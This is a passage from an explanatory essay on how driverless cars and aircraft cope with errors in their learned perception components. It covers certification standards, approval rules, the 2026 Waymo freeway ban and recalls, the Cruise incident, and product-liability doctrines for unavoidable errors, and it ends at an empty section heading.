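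Separately trained neural networks also tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the images that Dunn and colleagues generated to fool one ImageNet classifier also fooled two others. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither study measured how often two pedestrian detectors fail together, but both are reasons not to assume by default that the detectors fail independently.

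Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on something close to independence to deal with the sensing errors that RSS leaves open. They propose three sensing subsystems that decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with probability p per hour, and raises a false alarm with the same probability, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most

6 × c × p²

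The number c measures dependence between failures, and is 1 if they are independent and 2 if pairs of subsystems fail together twice as often as they would if independent. With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that engineers could test each subsystem for about 10⁵ hours instead of testing the whole system for 10⁹ hours.

This works only if c is small. If each subsystem shares 5% of its failures with each of the others, c is 5,000, and the limit becomes 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3,000 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue on physical grounds that c is small. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there.

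The argument is persuasive for sensor faults, but less so for scenes that are hard to interpret with any sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a San Francisco crash in which another car threw a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt any training set would have included such a scene. They accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but call it naive to multiply the components' failure rates. Engineers also can't confirm a small c by testing, because joint failures are too rare to observe, as Butler and Finelli argued about separately written programs.

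### One network from camera to steering wheel

Most of these methods assume that the software produces a list of detected objects before it decides how the car should move. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes this usual division into sensing, planning and acting, and mentions as an exception an experimental Nvidia car whose end-to-end network turned camera images directly into steering commands. Companies such as Tesla and Wayve have since developed driving software on the same principle.

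An end-to-end design makes errors harder to define. A pedestrian detector's answer is right or wrong for each image, but Stocco and Calzana point out that nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new scene. The right angle for a bend depends on the car's speed, and a slightly wrong one may do no harm if the next is better. They therefore count a misbehaviour only when the whole car breaks a requirement, for example by leaving the road. Engineers can still test the car as a whole, but they can no longer test separately whether it detected the pedestrian.

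End-to-end networks also don't output the distances and speeds that RSS needs. Developers can train the network to output detected objects as well as steering, but the steering may not depend on those detections, so a correct detection doesn't prove that the car will brake. A monitor can still check the network's commands against a safe distance, because the Simplex architecture requires no assumptions about the main controller. But the monitor needs its own perception system, with all the difficulties described above. SelfOracle is easier to apply to end-to-end networks because it uses only the camera images, and it was tested on networks of this kind.

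An end-to-end network has a safety advantage because it has no hand-written rules between components. Such rules can turn a small error into a crash, as in Tempe, where the software discarded the pedestrian's past positions each time her label changed. But investigators could identify that rule only because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment, and an end-to-end network doesn't have to produce either.

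## What certification rules require of learned components

Engineers who protect a vehicle from its predictor's mistakes often have to convince an authority that the protection is good enough. Aviation has the strictest rules, and they assume that people wrote the software. The main standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly.

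Developers assign each piece of software a level based on the worst result its failure could have. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives in DO-178C, most of them about how developers plan, review, test and document their work. The standard sets no failure rate. The limit of one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ flight hours applies to whole aircraft functions, which engineers assess under a companion standard, ARP4754.

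Levy and Perl write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has resulted from a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as its requirements wrongly specified. DO-178C is very good at ensuring that code meets its requirements, but there are no complete requirements for a pedestrian detector.

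### Full coverage from one image

Under DO-178C, developers must trace each part of the code to a requirement, and each requirement to the tests that check it. They then measure how much of the code the tests run. At Level C the tests must run every statement, at Level B they must also take every branch, and at Level A they must satisfy MC/DC, the criterion that Sun and colleagues adapted to neural networks. Code that no test reaches suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose.

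This works badly for a neural network because the program that runs it is short and repetitive. For each unit, it does little more than this:

total = bias + sum of (weight × input)

if total > 0, output the total; otherwise output 0

A single image runs both lines for every unit. It also takes both branches, because some totals are positive and others negative. The decision contains only one condition, so taking both branches also satisfies MC/DC. One photograph of a pedestrian can therefore cover nearly all of the detector's code, but it shows only how the detector responds to that photograph. Replacing all 7.5 million of SMIRK's weights and biases with random numbers would ruin the detector but barely change this code's coverage.

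DO-178C has rules for data files that change how a program behaves, and a file of weights could count as one. But developers must check such data against requirements, and there are no requirements for the value of any particular weight.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's answer is a process called learning assurance, which applies the same discipline to the data and the training. It first published guidance on this in 2021 and expanded it in 2024. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the process would go roughly as follows:

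1. The developers define the operating domain in terms of the network's inputs, such as distance, approach angle, light and weather.
2. They show that their images are correctly labelled and represent the whole domain, and they keep the test images separate from the training images.
3. They record how they chose and trained the network, and estimate how well it will perform on new images.
4. They test the trained network, including its stability under small changes and its behaviour in adverse conditions.
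5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.

These steps make the work much easier to inspect, but the developers still have to judge whether the images represent the domain, and a test score still can't demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

EASA divides AI into Level 1, which assists a person, Level 2, which works in a team with a person, and Level 3, which acts largely on its own. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels and excludes systems that keep learning in service. EASA also expected to restrict the use of networks in items that need either of the two highest levels of design assurance. The guidance could therefore offer a route to approval for a network that points out a runway to a pilot, but not for one that lands an airliner unsupervised.

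EASA began turning the guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was moving toward separate requirements for each area of aviation.

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are developing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to go with these rules. It is meant to give companies an agreed method for machine learning that an authority can accept, as DO-178C does for ordinary code. It was still a draft in 2025, and the first edition was planned to cover networks that developers train in advance and then leave unchanged. After publication, each authority would still have to recognise it as an accepted method.

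The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and extend approval as it gains experience. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it. It sets no requirements for companies to meet. Until such requirements exist, a company that wants to use a neural network in an aircraft has to negotiate conditions with the FAA case by case.

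### Hazards without a malfunction

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 has a similar gap. It covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but a detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases, which it calls functional insufficiencies, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

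Engineers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They sort possible driving scenes into four groups by whether the scene is hazardous and whether they know about it. Low sun, for example, starts as an unknown hazard. Once a test reveals it, they can retrain the detector, add a radar or keep the car off the road at sunset, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for hazards they don't yet know about and argue that few remain.

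This describes the problem of a fallible predictor much better than ISO 26262 does. But nobody can count unknown hazards, so engineers have to estimate them from road tests and simulation. The limits on mileage evidence described earlier apply to these estimates, and the developer usually chooses how much remaining risk to accept.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components. It covers the component's safety requirements, data quality, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. A PAS (publicly available specification) needs less consensus than a full standard, and ISO must convert it into one or withdraw it within six years.

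UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the complete autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and mistakes that the case should address. It doesn't set minimum performance levels or require any particular technology. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The quality of the result depends heavily on the assessor, who has to notice what the developer left out.

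All four documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. The next section discusses whether following them protects a company in court.

### Who approves a driverless car

| Where | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations | A national approval authority, before sale | Company documents, an audit, track and road tests |
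| United States, federal rules | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Compliance with equipment standards; regulators can act on defects later |
| California, driverless services | The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), before testing and deployment | Test miles and a safety case |

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a freeway without the driver's attention. Germany used it in December 2021 to approve a Mercedes-Benz system. It contains exact requirements for some situations. If another vehicle cuts in at a speed lower by v metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds

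v/12 + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the time to impact at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to avoid a collision, and the second allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The original version of the regulation, which allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, also required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h.

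An examiner can test these requirements on a track without knowing whether the car contains a neural network. This is an advantage, but a track test covers only a few pedestrians in a few positions, so the audit of the company's development process has to cover the rest. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, due for a vote in June 2026, relies even more on this kind of evidence, combining a safety case and an audit with tests and monitoring in service.

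Levy and Perl criticise the EU's AI Act for not giving a number for acceptable risk. The voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't give one either. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles does suggest an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/λ rule, demonstrating this would take 30 million hours without a death, so a manufacturer can't show that a new type of vehicle meets the limit through test driving before approval.

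California's requirements are more modest. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules it adopted in April 2026 as its most comprehensive so far. Companies must test with a driver, then without one, before offering a service. A car needs 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases, and its maker must submit "a structured safety case", according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A car with the same injury-crash rate as Waymo's human benchmark would have a 69% chance of driving all 100,000 miles without an injury crash. The test miles can therefore expose a very bad system, but the maker has to use the safety case to argue that its system is safe.

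### Whether instability is illegal

In their 2021 preprint, Bastounis and colleagues write that current AI techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors" because they lack robustness. They make the remark in passing, without legal analysis, and base it on an April 2021 European Commission outline of the AI Act, under which high-risk systems would need a "high level of robustness, security and accuracy".

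The final Act is less demanding. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups and fail-safe plans. A system with an unstable predictor could therefore comply if its other parts limit the effects of the predictor's mistakes.

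The article also mentions adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and control such attacks. That requirement would make little sense if a system were illegal merely because adversarial examples for it exist. Article 8 adds that compliance should take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and in image classification even the most robust networks remain unstable.

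Instability alone therefore doesn't breach Article 15, but ignoring it could. Suppose police use a network to identify people in camera footage, and a pattern printed on a pair of glasses reliably defeats it. Suspects have an obvious motive to wear the glasses. A developer who never tested for such attacks, or who rejected an effective defence to save money, would find it hard to argue that the network's robustness was appropriate.

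The article doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, because Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is partly a response to this. Bastounis and colleagues' remark may apply most strongly to aviation, because EASA's guidance explicitly requires developers to verify a network's stability across its operating domain. A network that failed this check would not get approval, but that would not make the technique illegal, and another network with few inputs or a monitor behind it might pass.

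Article 15 was originally due to apply to listed uses such as policing from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Under those dates, Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a post by the European research project THEMIS 5.0, covers other new rules under the Act that apply from 2 December 2026.

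### California bars Waymo from its freeways

Approval doesn't end a regulator's control. Waymo had permission to carry passengers on California's freeways when its cars began driving into construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
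| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to update its software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state |
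| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

This account of events up to June is based on *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. That first recall covered 3,871 cars. A US recall formally requires the manufacturer to fix a safety defect, but the cars need not go back to a workshop. Waymo sent the new software to every car by 29 June.

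The DMV has power over Waymo because Waymo needs its permits to operate. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV may revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In this case the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits instead of revoking them, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

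Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said Waymo's freeway service was an imminent hazard because the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He told KQED that the November incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, so the failure of those measures was part of the DMV's case (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

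Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the service had run. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel.

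Waymo's excellent crash record doesn't settle the disagreement, because its human benchmark excludes freeways and crash counts omit cases where a car drives past a road crew without hitting anyone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update made incursions rarer without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. But eleven incidents in about six weeks show that the update didn't eliminate incursions, which are dangerous because a crew in a closed lane has little protection from a car at freeway speed.

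### What went wrong in the software

The June recall report doesn't establish that a neural network caused the incursions by failing to recognise the cones. It never mentions a neural network, and the field for a description of the cause is blank. In the report, Waymo attributes the incursions to a system that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A recognition failure would probably be a predictor's error, but wrong priorities could come from a rule that an engineer wrote, a learned planner, or both.

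The fix doesn't identify the cause either, because Waymo changed several things at once. It improved how its cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible zone. It also changed its operations so that cars would avoid planned closures and remote staff could help more. Combining these changes was sensible because a car needs protection from all of these failures, but it means we can't tell from the problem's return in autumn which part of the fix was inadequate.

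In ISO 21448's terms, closed freeway lanes became a known hazard no later than April. Waymo then had to show that its cars could handle closures in general, not only the ones that had already caused trouble. That is hard because crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways.

Both November recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, Rivers reports. One again concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

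NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations happened after the update, Claims Journal reports. Replacing a cracked brake hose reliably removes the defect, but after a software update the company needs new evidence that the car behaves correctly in scenes its engineers haven't seen.

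The DMV's order concerns what the cars did, so the DMV did not have to decide whether a network was at fault. The order will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. The amount of proof needed depends on what "reliably" means. If it meant no more than one incursion per 1,000 closures, the 3/λ rule would require about 3,000 varied closures without an incursion, all with the same version of the software.

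## Whether an unavoidable error counts as a product defect

A court hearing a product-liability claim must decide whether the product was defective, whereas California could bar Waymo from its freeways without deciding whether a network was at fault. Legal tests differ on whether an error that the manufacturer could not have removed makes a product defective.

A hypothetical crash shows how they differ. A manufacturer sells driverless cars to a taxi company, and the fleet hits 80% fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers. One of the cars hits a woman on a crosswalk. The camera had a clear view of her, but the detector's confidence never reached the threshold for reporting a pedestrian. The car's weights match the master copy, and all its hardware worked. In the manufacturer's tests, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians in similar scenes, and its engineers can't explain why it missed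 this one.

The woman can sue the manufacturer even though she never bought anything from it. As Sharkey recounts, American law has allowed this since *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early case about cars. Because the car left the factory exactly as intended, her lawyers can't easily claim a manufacturing defect, so they have to argue mainly that the design was defective.

### What people expect of a car

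The oldest of the modern American tests, the consumer-expectations test, comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965. That section makes a seller liable for a defective product that is "unreasonably dangerous", even if the seller took all possible care. A product is unreasonably dangerous under this test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

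The woman's argument is that people expect a car to brake for someone in plain view. The manufacturer could reply that she isn't a consumer, but California's Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in 1969. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, if anything, because they can't inspect the product or choose another one.

A better reply is that nobody expects any car to avoid every collision. The result then depends on what people do expect. If they expect the car to see whatever a careful driver would see, it failed. If they know that the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, they may not be surprised. The legal scholar Miriam Buiten points out that the public may judge such risks badly, because AI systems make different mistakes from people. She adds that expectations change over time. If people distrust driverless cars at first, they expect less of them and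 the test is lenient, but it becomes stricter as trust grows.

In 1994, California's Supreme Court restricted the test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes at a stoplight. For more technical questions, jurors must weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Either approach could apply to the crosswalk crash, since jurors can understand what the car did but would need an expert to explain why.

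### A safer design

Most American courts now use some form of this weighing, known as the risk-utility test, for design defects. The stricter version in the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted this requirement, but a claimant who can meet it has a much stronger case under any version.

Suppose the woman's expert proposes adding a radar that costs $300 per car, or $3 million for a fleet of 10,000. If it would prevent five serious injuries over the life of the fleet, and the court values each at $1 million, the benefit exceeds the cost and leaving out the radar looks unreasonable. If it would prevent only two, the manufacturer has a good defence. The expert must also count accidents the radar would cause, such as rear-end collisions when a false alarm makes the car brake hard.

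The product is the whole car, so the alternative design doesn't have to be a better network. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape liability by citing a theorem that every detector makes some mistakes if it could have added a sensor, slowed the car near crosswalks or lowered the detector's threshold.

Claims about the network itself vary in strength. If the detector had missed a child, the experiment by Bennaceur and colleagues would help the claimant, because retraining fixed that fault in normal weather. A claim that the manufacturer should have used adversarial training would be weaker if the more robust network made more mistakes when nobody was attacking it, as happened with the CIFAR-10 images.

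After a crash, engineers can nearly always retrain a detector to recognise the person it missed, but that doesn't show that they could have known to do so beforehand. The woman's expert needs to show that a reasonable test before sale would have revealed the weakness, or that a known general improvement would have saved her.

That requires the manufacturer's data and an expensive expert. California has reduced the burden since 1978. A claimant there has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

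Buiten also points out that under any test resembling negligence, a company has little reason to take precautions that a court can't observe. It may even avoid investigating a risk, because the investigation would produce evidence that it could have done more. For example, a developer that searches systematically for missed pedestrians, as described in the section on random testing, creates a list of known failures that a claimant's lawyer could use against it.

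### The malfunction doctrine and the "perfection tax"

Under the malfunction doctrine, a claimant in some cases doesn't have to identify what was wrong with the product. A court may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only because of a defect, and if other causes don't fully explain it. For example, the owner of a new kettle that catches fire in normal use doesn't have to find the faulty wire. In 2013 a federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to software. He allowed a claim that a Toyota had accelerated by itself to go to a jury, even though the claimant's experts had not identified the precise fault.

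The doctrine suits the woman's case because she can describe what the car did but not what was wrong with its millions of weights. The manufacturer would answer that even a well-designed detector occasionally misses a pedestrian, so a single miss is not evidence of a defect.

In July 2026 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that current American doctrine makes it too hard for the manufacturer to use this answer. His view carries some weight because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

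His argument starts from the *Restatement (Third)*'s definition of a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This definition works for physical goods. For example, an airbag's designers intend it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If it inflates as intended and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned.

Developers usually give an AI system's safety measures a different kind of goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended behaviour is then the safe outcome itself, so every crash counts as a malfunction, even if the developers were careful and the error was unavoidable. This makes them strictly liable for anything short of perfection. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and objects that it penalises measures that reduce harm.

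He proposes returning to what he believes section 402A originally meant. Building on research by the legal scholar Michael Green, he argues that the section rested on a tort-law warranty, a promise that the product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. This warranty doesn't depend on a contract, and a seller can't disclaim it. The court would ask whether the car performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. If the manufacturer has adequately warned consumers about the remaining danger, they don't expect complete safety, and a crash alone no longer proves a malfunction.

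The "perfection tax" depends on how a court reads the developer's intentions. SMIRK's developers required an accuracy of 93%, so an occasional miss fits what they intended. A court could read the crosswalk detector's specification the same way and find no malfunction even under the current definition. But then a manufacturer could reduce its liability by writing a modest target into its documents, which is a good reason to prefer a test based on something the manufacturer doesn't control.

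Geistfeld's remedy also works better for passengers than for pedestrians. A passenger can read a warning before getting in, but the woman on the crosswalk received none and could not have declined the risk. A court would have to decide whether a warning to the taxi company's customers changes what she was entitled to expect.

### Products that nobody can make safe

Another part of section 402A, comment k, seems to describe unavoidable errors exactly. It covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can make safe for their ordinary use with present knowledge. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which sometimes had very serious side effects, but untreated rabies is almost always fatal. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings.

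The manufacturer could make the same case for its cars. Nobody can reduce their error rate to zero, but they prevent four out of five collisions with pedestrians. Without them, the woman and everyone else on foot would be in more danger.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a vaccine's side effects may be inseparable from how it works, but a car can be made safer even if its detector can't. The manufacturer would have to rule out measures such as adding radar or lowering the car's speed before relying on this argument. Second, patients receive the vaccine's benefit themselves, and they or their doctors can weigh the warning. Courts have mostly applied comment k to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, so a carmaker would be asking them to extend it to injured bystanders.

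In 1986, Congress protected makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits over unavoidable side effects, but it also created a fund for the injured, financed by a tax on each dose. Comment k provides no such fund, so on its own it would leave the woman without compensation.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A claimant can sometimes avoid arguing about the network at all. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

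Any claim that the car should have avoided hitting her would have been difficult, because another driver had caused the first collision and the car had little time to react.

The car's second movement is much easier to challenge as a defect. The alternative design is a rule that the car must stay still after a collision until it has established that nobody is underneath or a person has checked. This rule costs little and doesn't require a better network. A claimant's expert could explain it to a jury without mentioning weights or training data.

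Perception errors contributed, because the software misjudged the impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. But Cruise's engineers decided that the car should move when its information might be wrong. As in Tempe, a predictor's error led to a serious injury because of a rule that people wrote.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would remain stationary in more cases. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise was able to address the problem with a software update, even though an event that rare would barely affect a fleet's average safety.

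Federal courts would not normally let a claimant use such a repair to prove that the original design was defective, though they may admit it if the manufacturer denies that a safer design was feasible. California's courts are more willing to admit such evidence in strict-liability cases. No court applied these rules to Cruise's manoeuvre, because the company settled with the victim.

The lawyers in the crosswalk case would look for a similar decision. They might find that the detector had reported a confidence just below the threshold for two seconds, and that the planning software ignored everything under the threshold. An engineer could have programmed the car to slow down near a crosswalk whenever the detector's output was uncertain. If the records show no such decision, the woman can point only to the network's unexplained error.

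### When the victim cannot prove a defect

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn that people may become unable to contest decisions involving AI without special access, support or knowledge. They still see private lawsuits as a critical way to curb AI's risks, especially when governments fail to act. A defect test that victims can hardly ever meet would remove the pressure that these lawsuits put on manufacturers.

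Under strict enterprise liability, a company pays for every injury its system causes, whether or not anyone finds a defect. The main case for this rule is that it gives the company a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, including precautions in training that no court could observe. The rule also spreads the cost of the remaining injuries over all the company's customers, instead of leaving it with the people its cars hit.

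Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) sets out this reasoning and objects that it ignores the cost of insurance. The woman's health insurance may already cover her hospital bills. Under strict liability, the manufacturer's insurer covers the same injury, and the manufacturer raises prices to cover the premium, so the public pays twice to insure the same loss. If strict liability prevents injuries worth two cents per mile but adds three cents per mile in duplicate insurance, the people it is meant to protect are worse off.

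The objection is strongest where most people have good insurance. It is weaker for losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as lost wages. American health insurers can also often reclaim their payments from the damages, which reduces the duplication. The sums may also be small for a very safe fleet. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, paying an average of $100,000 per injury crash would cost about seven cents per mile, and Waymo's cars did not cause all of those crashes.

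A compensation fund could pay victims without anyone having to decide whether the vehicle was defective. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a proposed national fund for bodily injuries, financed by the manufacturers of highly automated vehicles. The article predicts that ordinary product liability will become extremely difficult to apply to such vehicles. The way the fund charges manufacturers would matter a great deal, because if each paid the same amount per car, none would gain by making its cars safer than its competitors' cars.

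Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation will each suit different uses of AI. Driverless cars are among the better candidates for strict liability because it is usually clear whom a car has hit, whereas it is much harder to show that a chatbot's bad advice caused somebody's loss.

### Judging the fleet instead of the crash

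Other scholars would keep the requirement of a defect but change what the court examines. In an influential 2017 article, Geistfeld pointed out that a single operating system in effect drives a whole fleet of autonomous vehicles. He therefore proposed judging the system's design by the fleet's overall performance, regardless of how the particular crash happened.

Under his proposal, a manufacturer would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and could do so by telling them the car's annual insurance premium. It would remain liable for other problems, including broken hardware, programming errors and most hacking. The fleet in the example is five times as safe for pedestrians, so if tests had shown this before sale and the manufacturer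 had given the warning, the woman would lose her case.

The proposal gives manufacturers a clear target and doesn't require a jury to understand a network. But the evidence may not be available when the manufacturer needs it. By the 3/λ rule, showing that a fleet has less than half the human death rate would take about 550 million miles without a death. The same test for injuries would take about 7.8 million miles without an injury, which is far more practical before sale but is weaker evidence about the worst crashes.

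Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, starts from a similar point in European law. In his summary, *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), he rejects the "human driver test", which compares what the car did in a particular situation with what a person would have done. Algorithms avoid many accidents that people cause, but the accidents they still have are ones that people could avoid. In the crosswalk crash, almost any attentive driver would have seen the woman, so the fleet would fail the human driver test even though it saves many lives.

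Wagner considers comparing algorithms with one another instead, but sees a problem with that too. Suppose three manufacturers' cars injure 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 people per million miles. If the best algorithm is the standard, the other two manufacturers must pay for all their accidents while the first pays for none. Wagner doubts that fair competition could continue under such a rule. A minimum standard somewhat below the best would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to decide where to set it.

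Buiten takes an economic approach, asking who can control a risk and who knows about it. She argues that the definition of a defect should assign each risk to the party best able to reduce it. Where a product carries a significant danger that users can't easily recognise, she favours strict liability, even if the producer has taken due care. The price then includes the cost of accidents, so people buy and use less of the product. This reasoning seems to favour the pedestrian, who has no control over the detector and doesn't know its weaknesses.

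But she also recognises that a higher price may keep more people driving, which is a drawback if AI is safer than they are. She cites an economic model by Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser in which stricter liability can slow both the spread of driverless cars and improvements in their safety. She would prefer regulators to set safety standards that courts could use as guidance when judging defects. She notes that judging defects by a fleet's average fits poorly with European law, because courts there have held that people may be entitled to expect more safety than a product statistically provides.

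An average can hide an error that the manufacturer could easily fix, and this is the most serious objection to using one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Pedestrians hit per billion miles | Human drivers | Fleet | Fleet after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 980 | 150 | 152 |
| In wheelchairs | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 162 |

The fleet easily passes Geistfeld's 2017 test, although it is two and a half times as dangerous as human drivers for people in wheelchairs. Retraining would prevent 40 of the fleet's collisions with wheelchair users and cause two other collisions. Under the risk-utility test, a claimant in a wheelchair could cite the retrained network as a safer design. This improvement would be irrelevant under a pure average test, and the manufacturer would have no legal reason to look for it.

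SMIRK's overall score, which barely reflected its detector's weakness at the edge of the camera's view, shows that the problem is not only theoretical.

A court could combine the two approaches by accepting the fleet's average as evidence that the design is reasonable in general, while still letting a claimant show that a particular group of errors was both unusually common and fixable. Sharkey emphasises that lawsuits bring out information about risks, using the example of side effects that appear only after a drug reaches many patients. Lawsuits can do this for a detector only if the manufacturer can't end every case by citing its average. But this compromise would help the woman on the crosswalk only if her lawyers could find a pattern behind the error.

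### The new European rules

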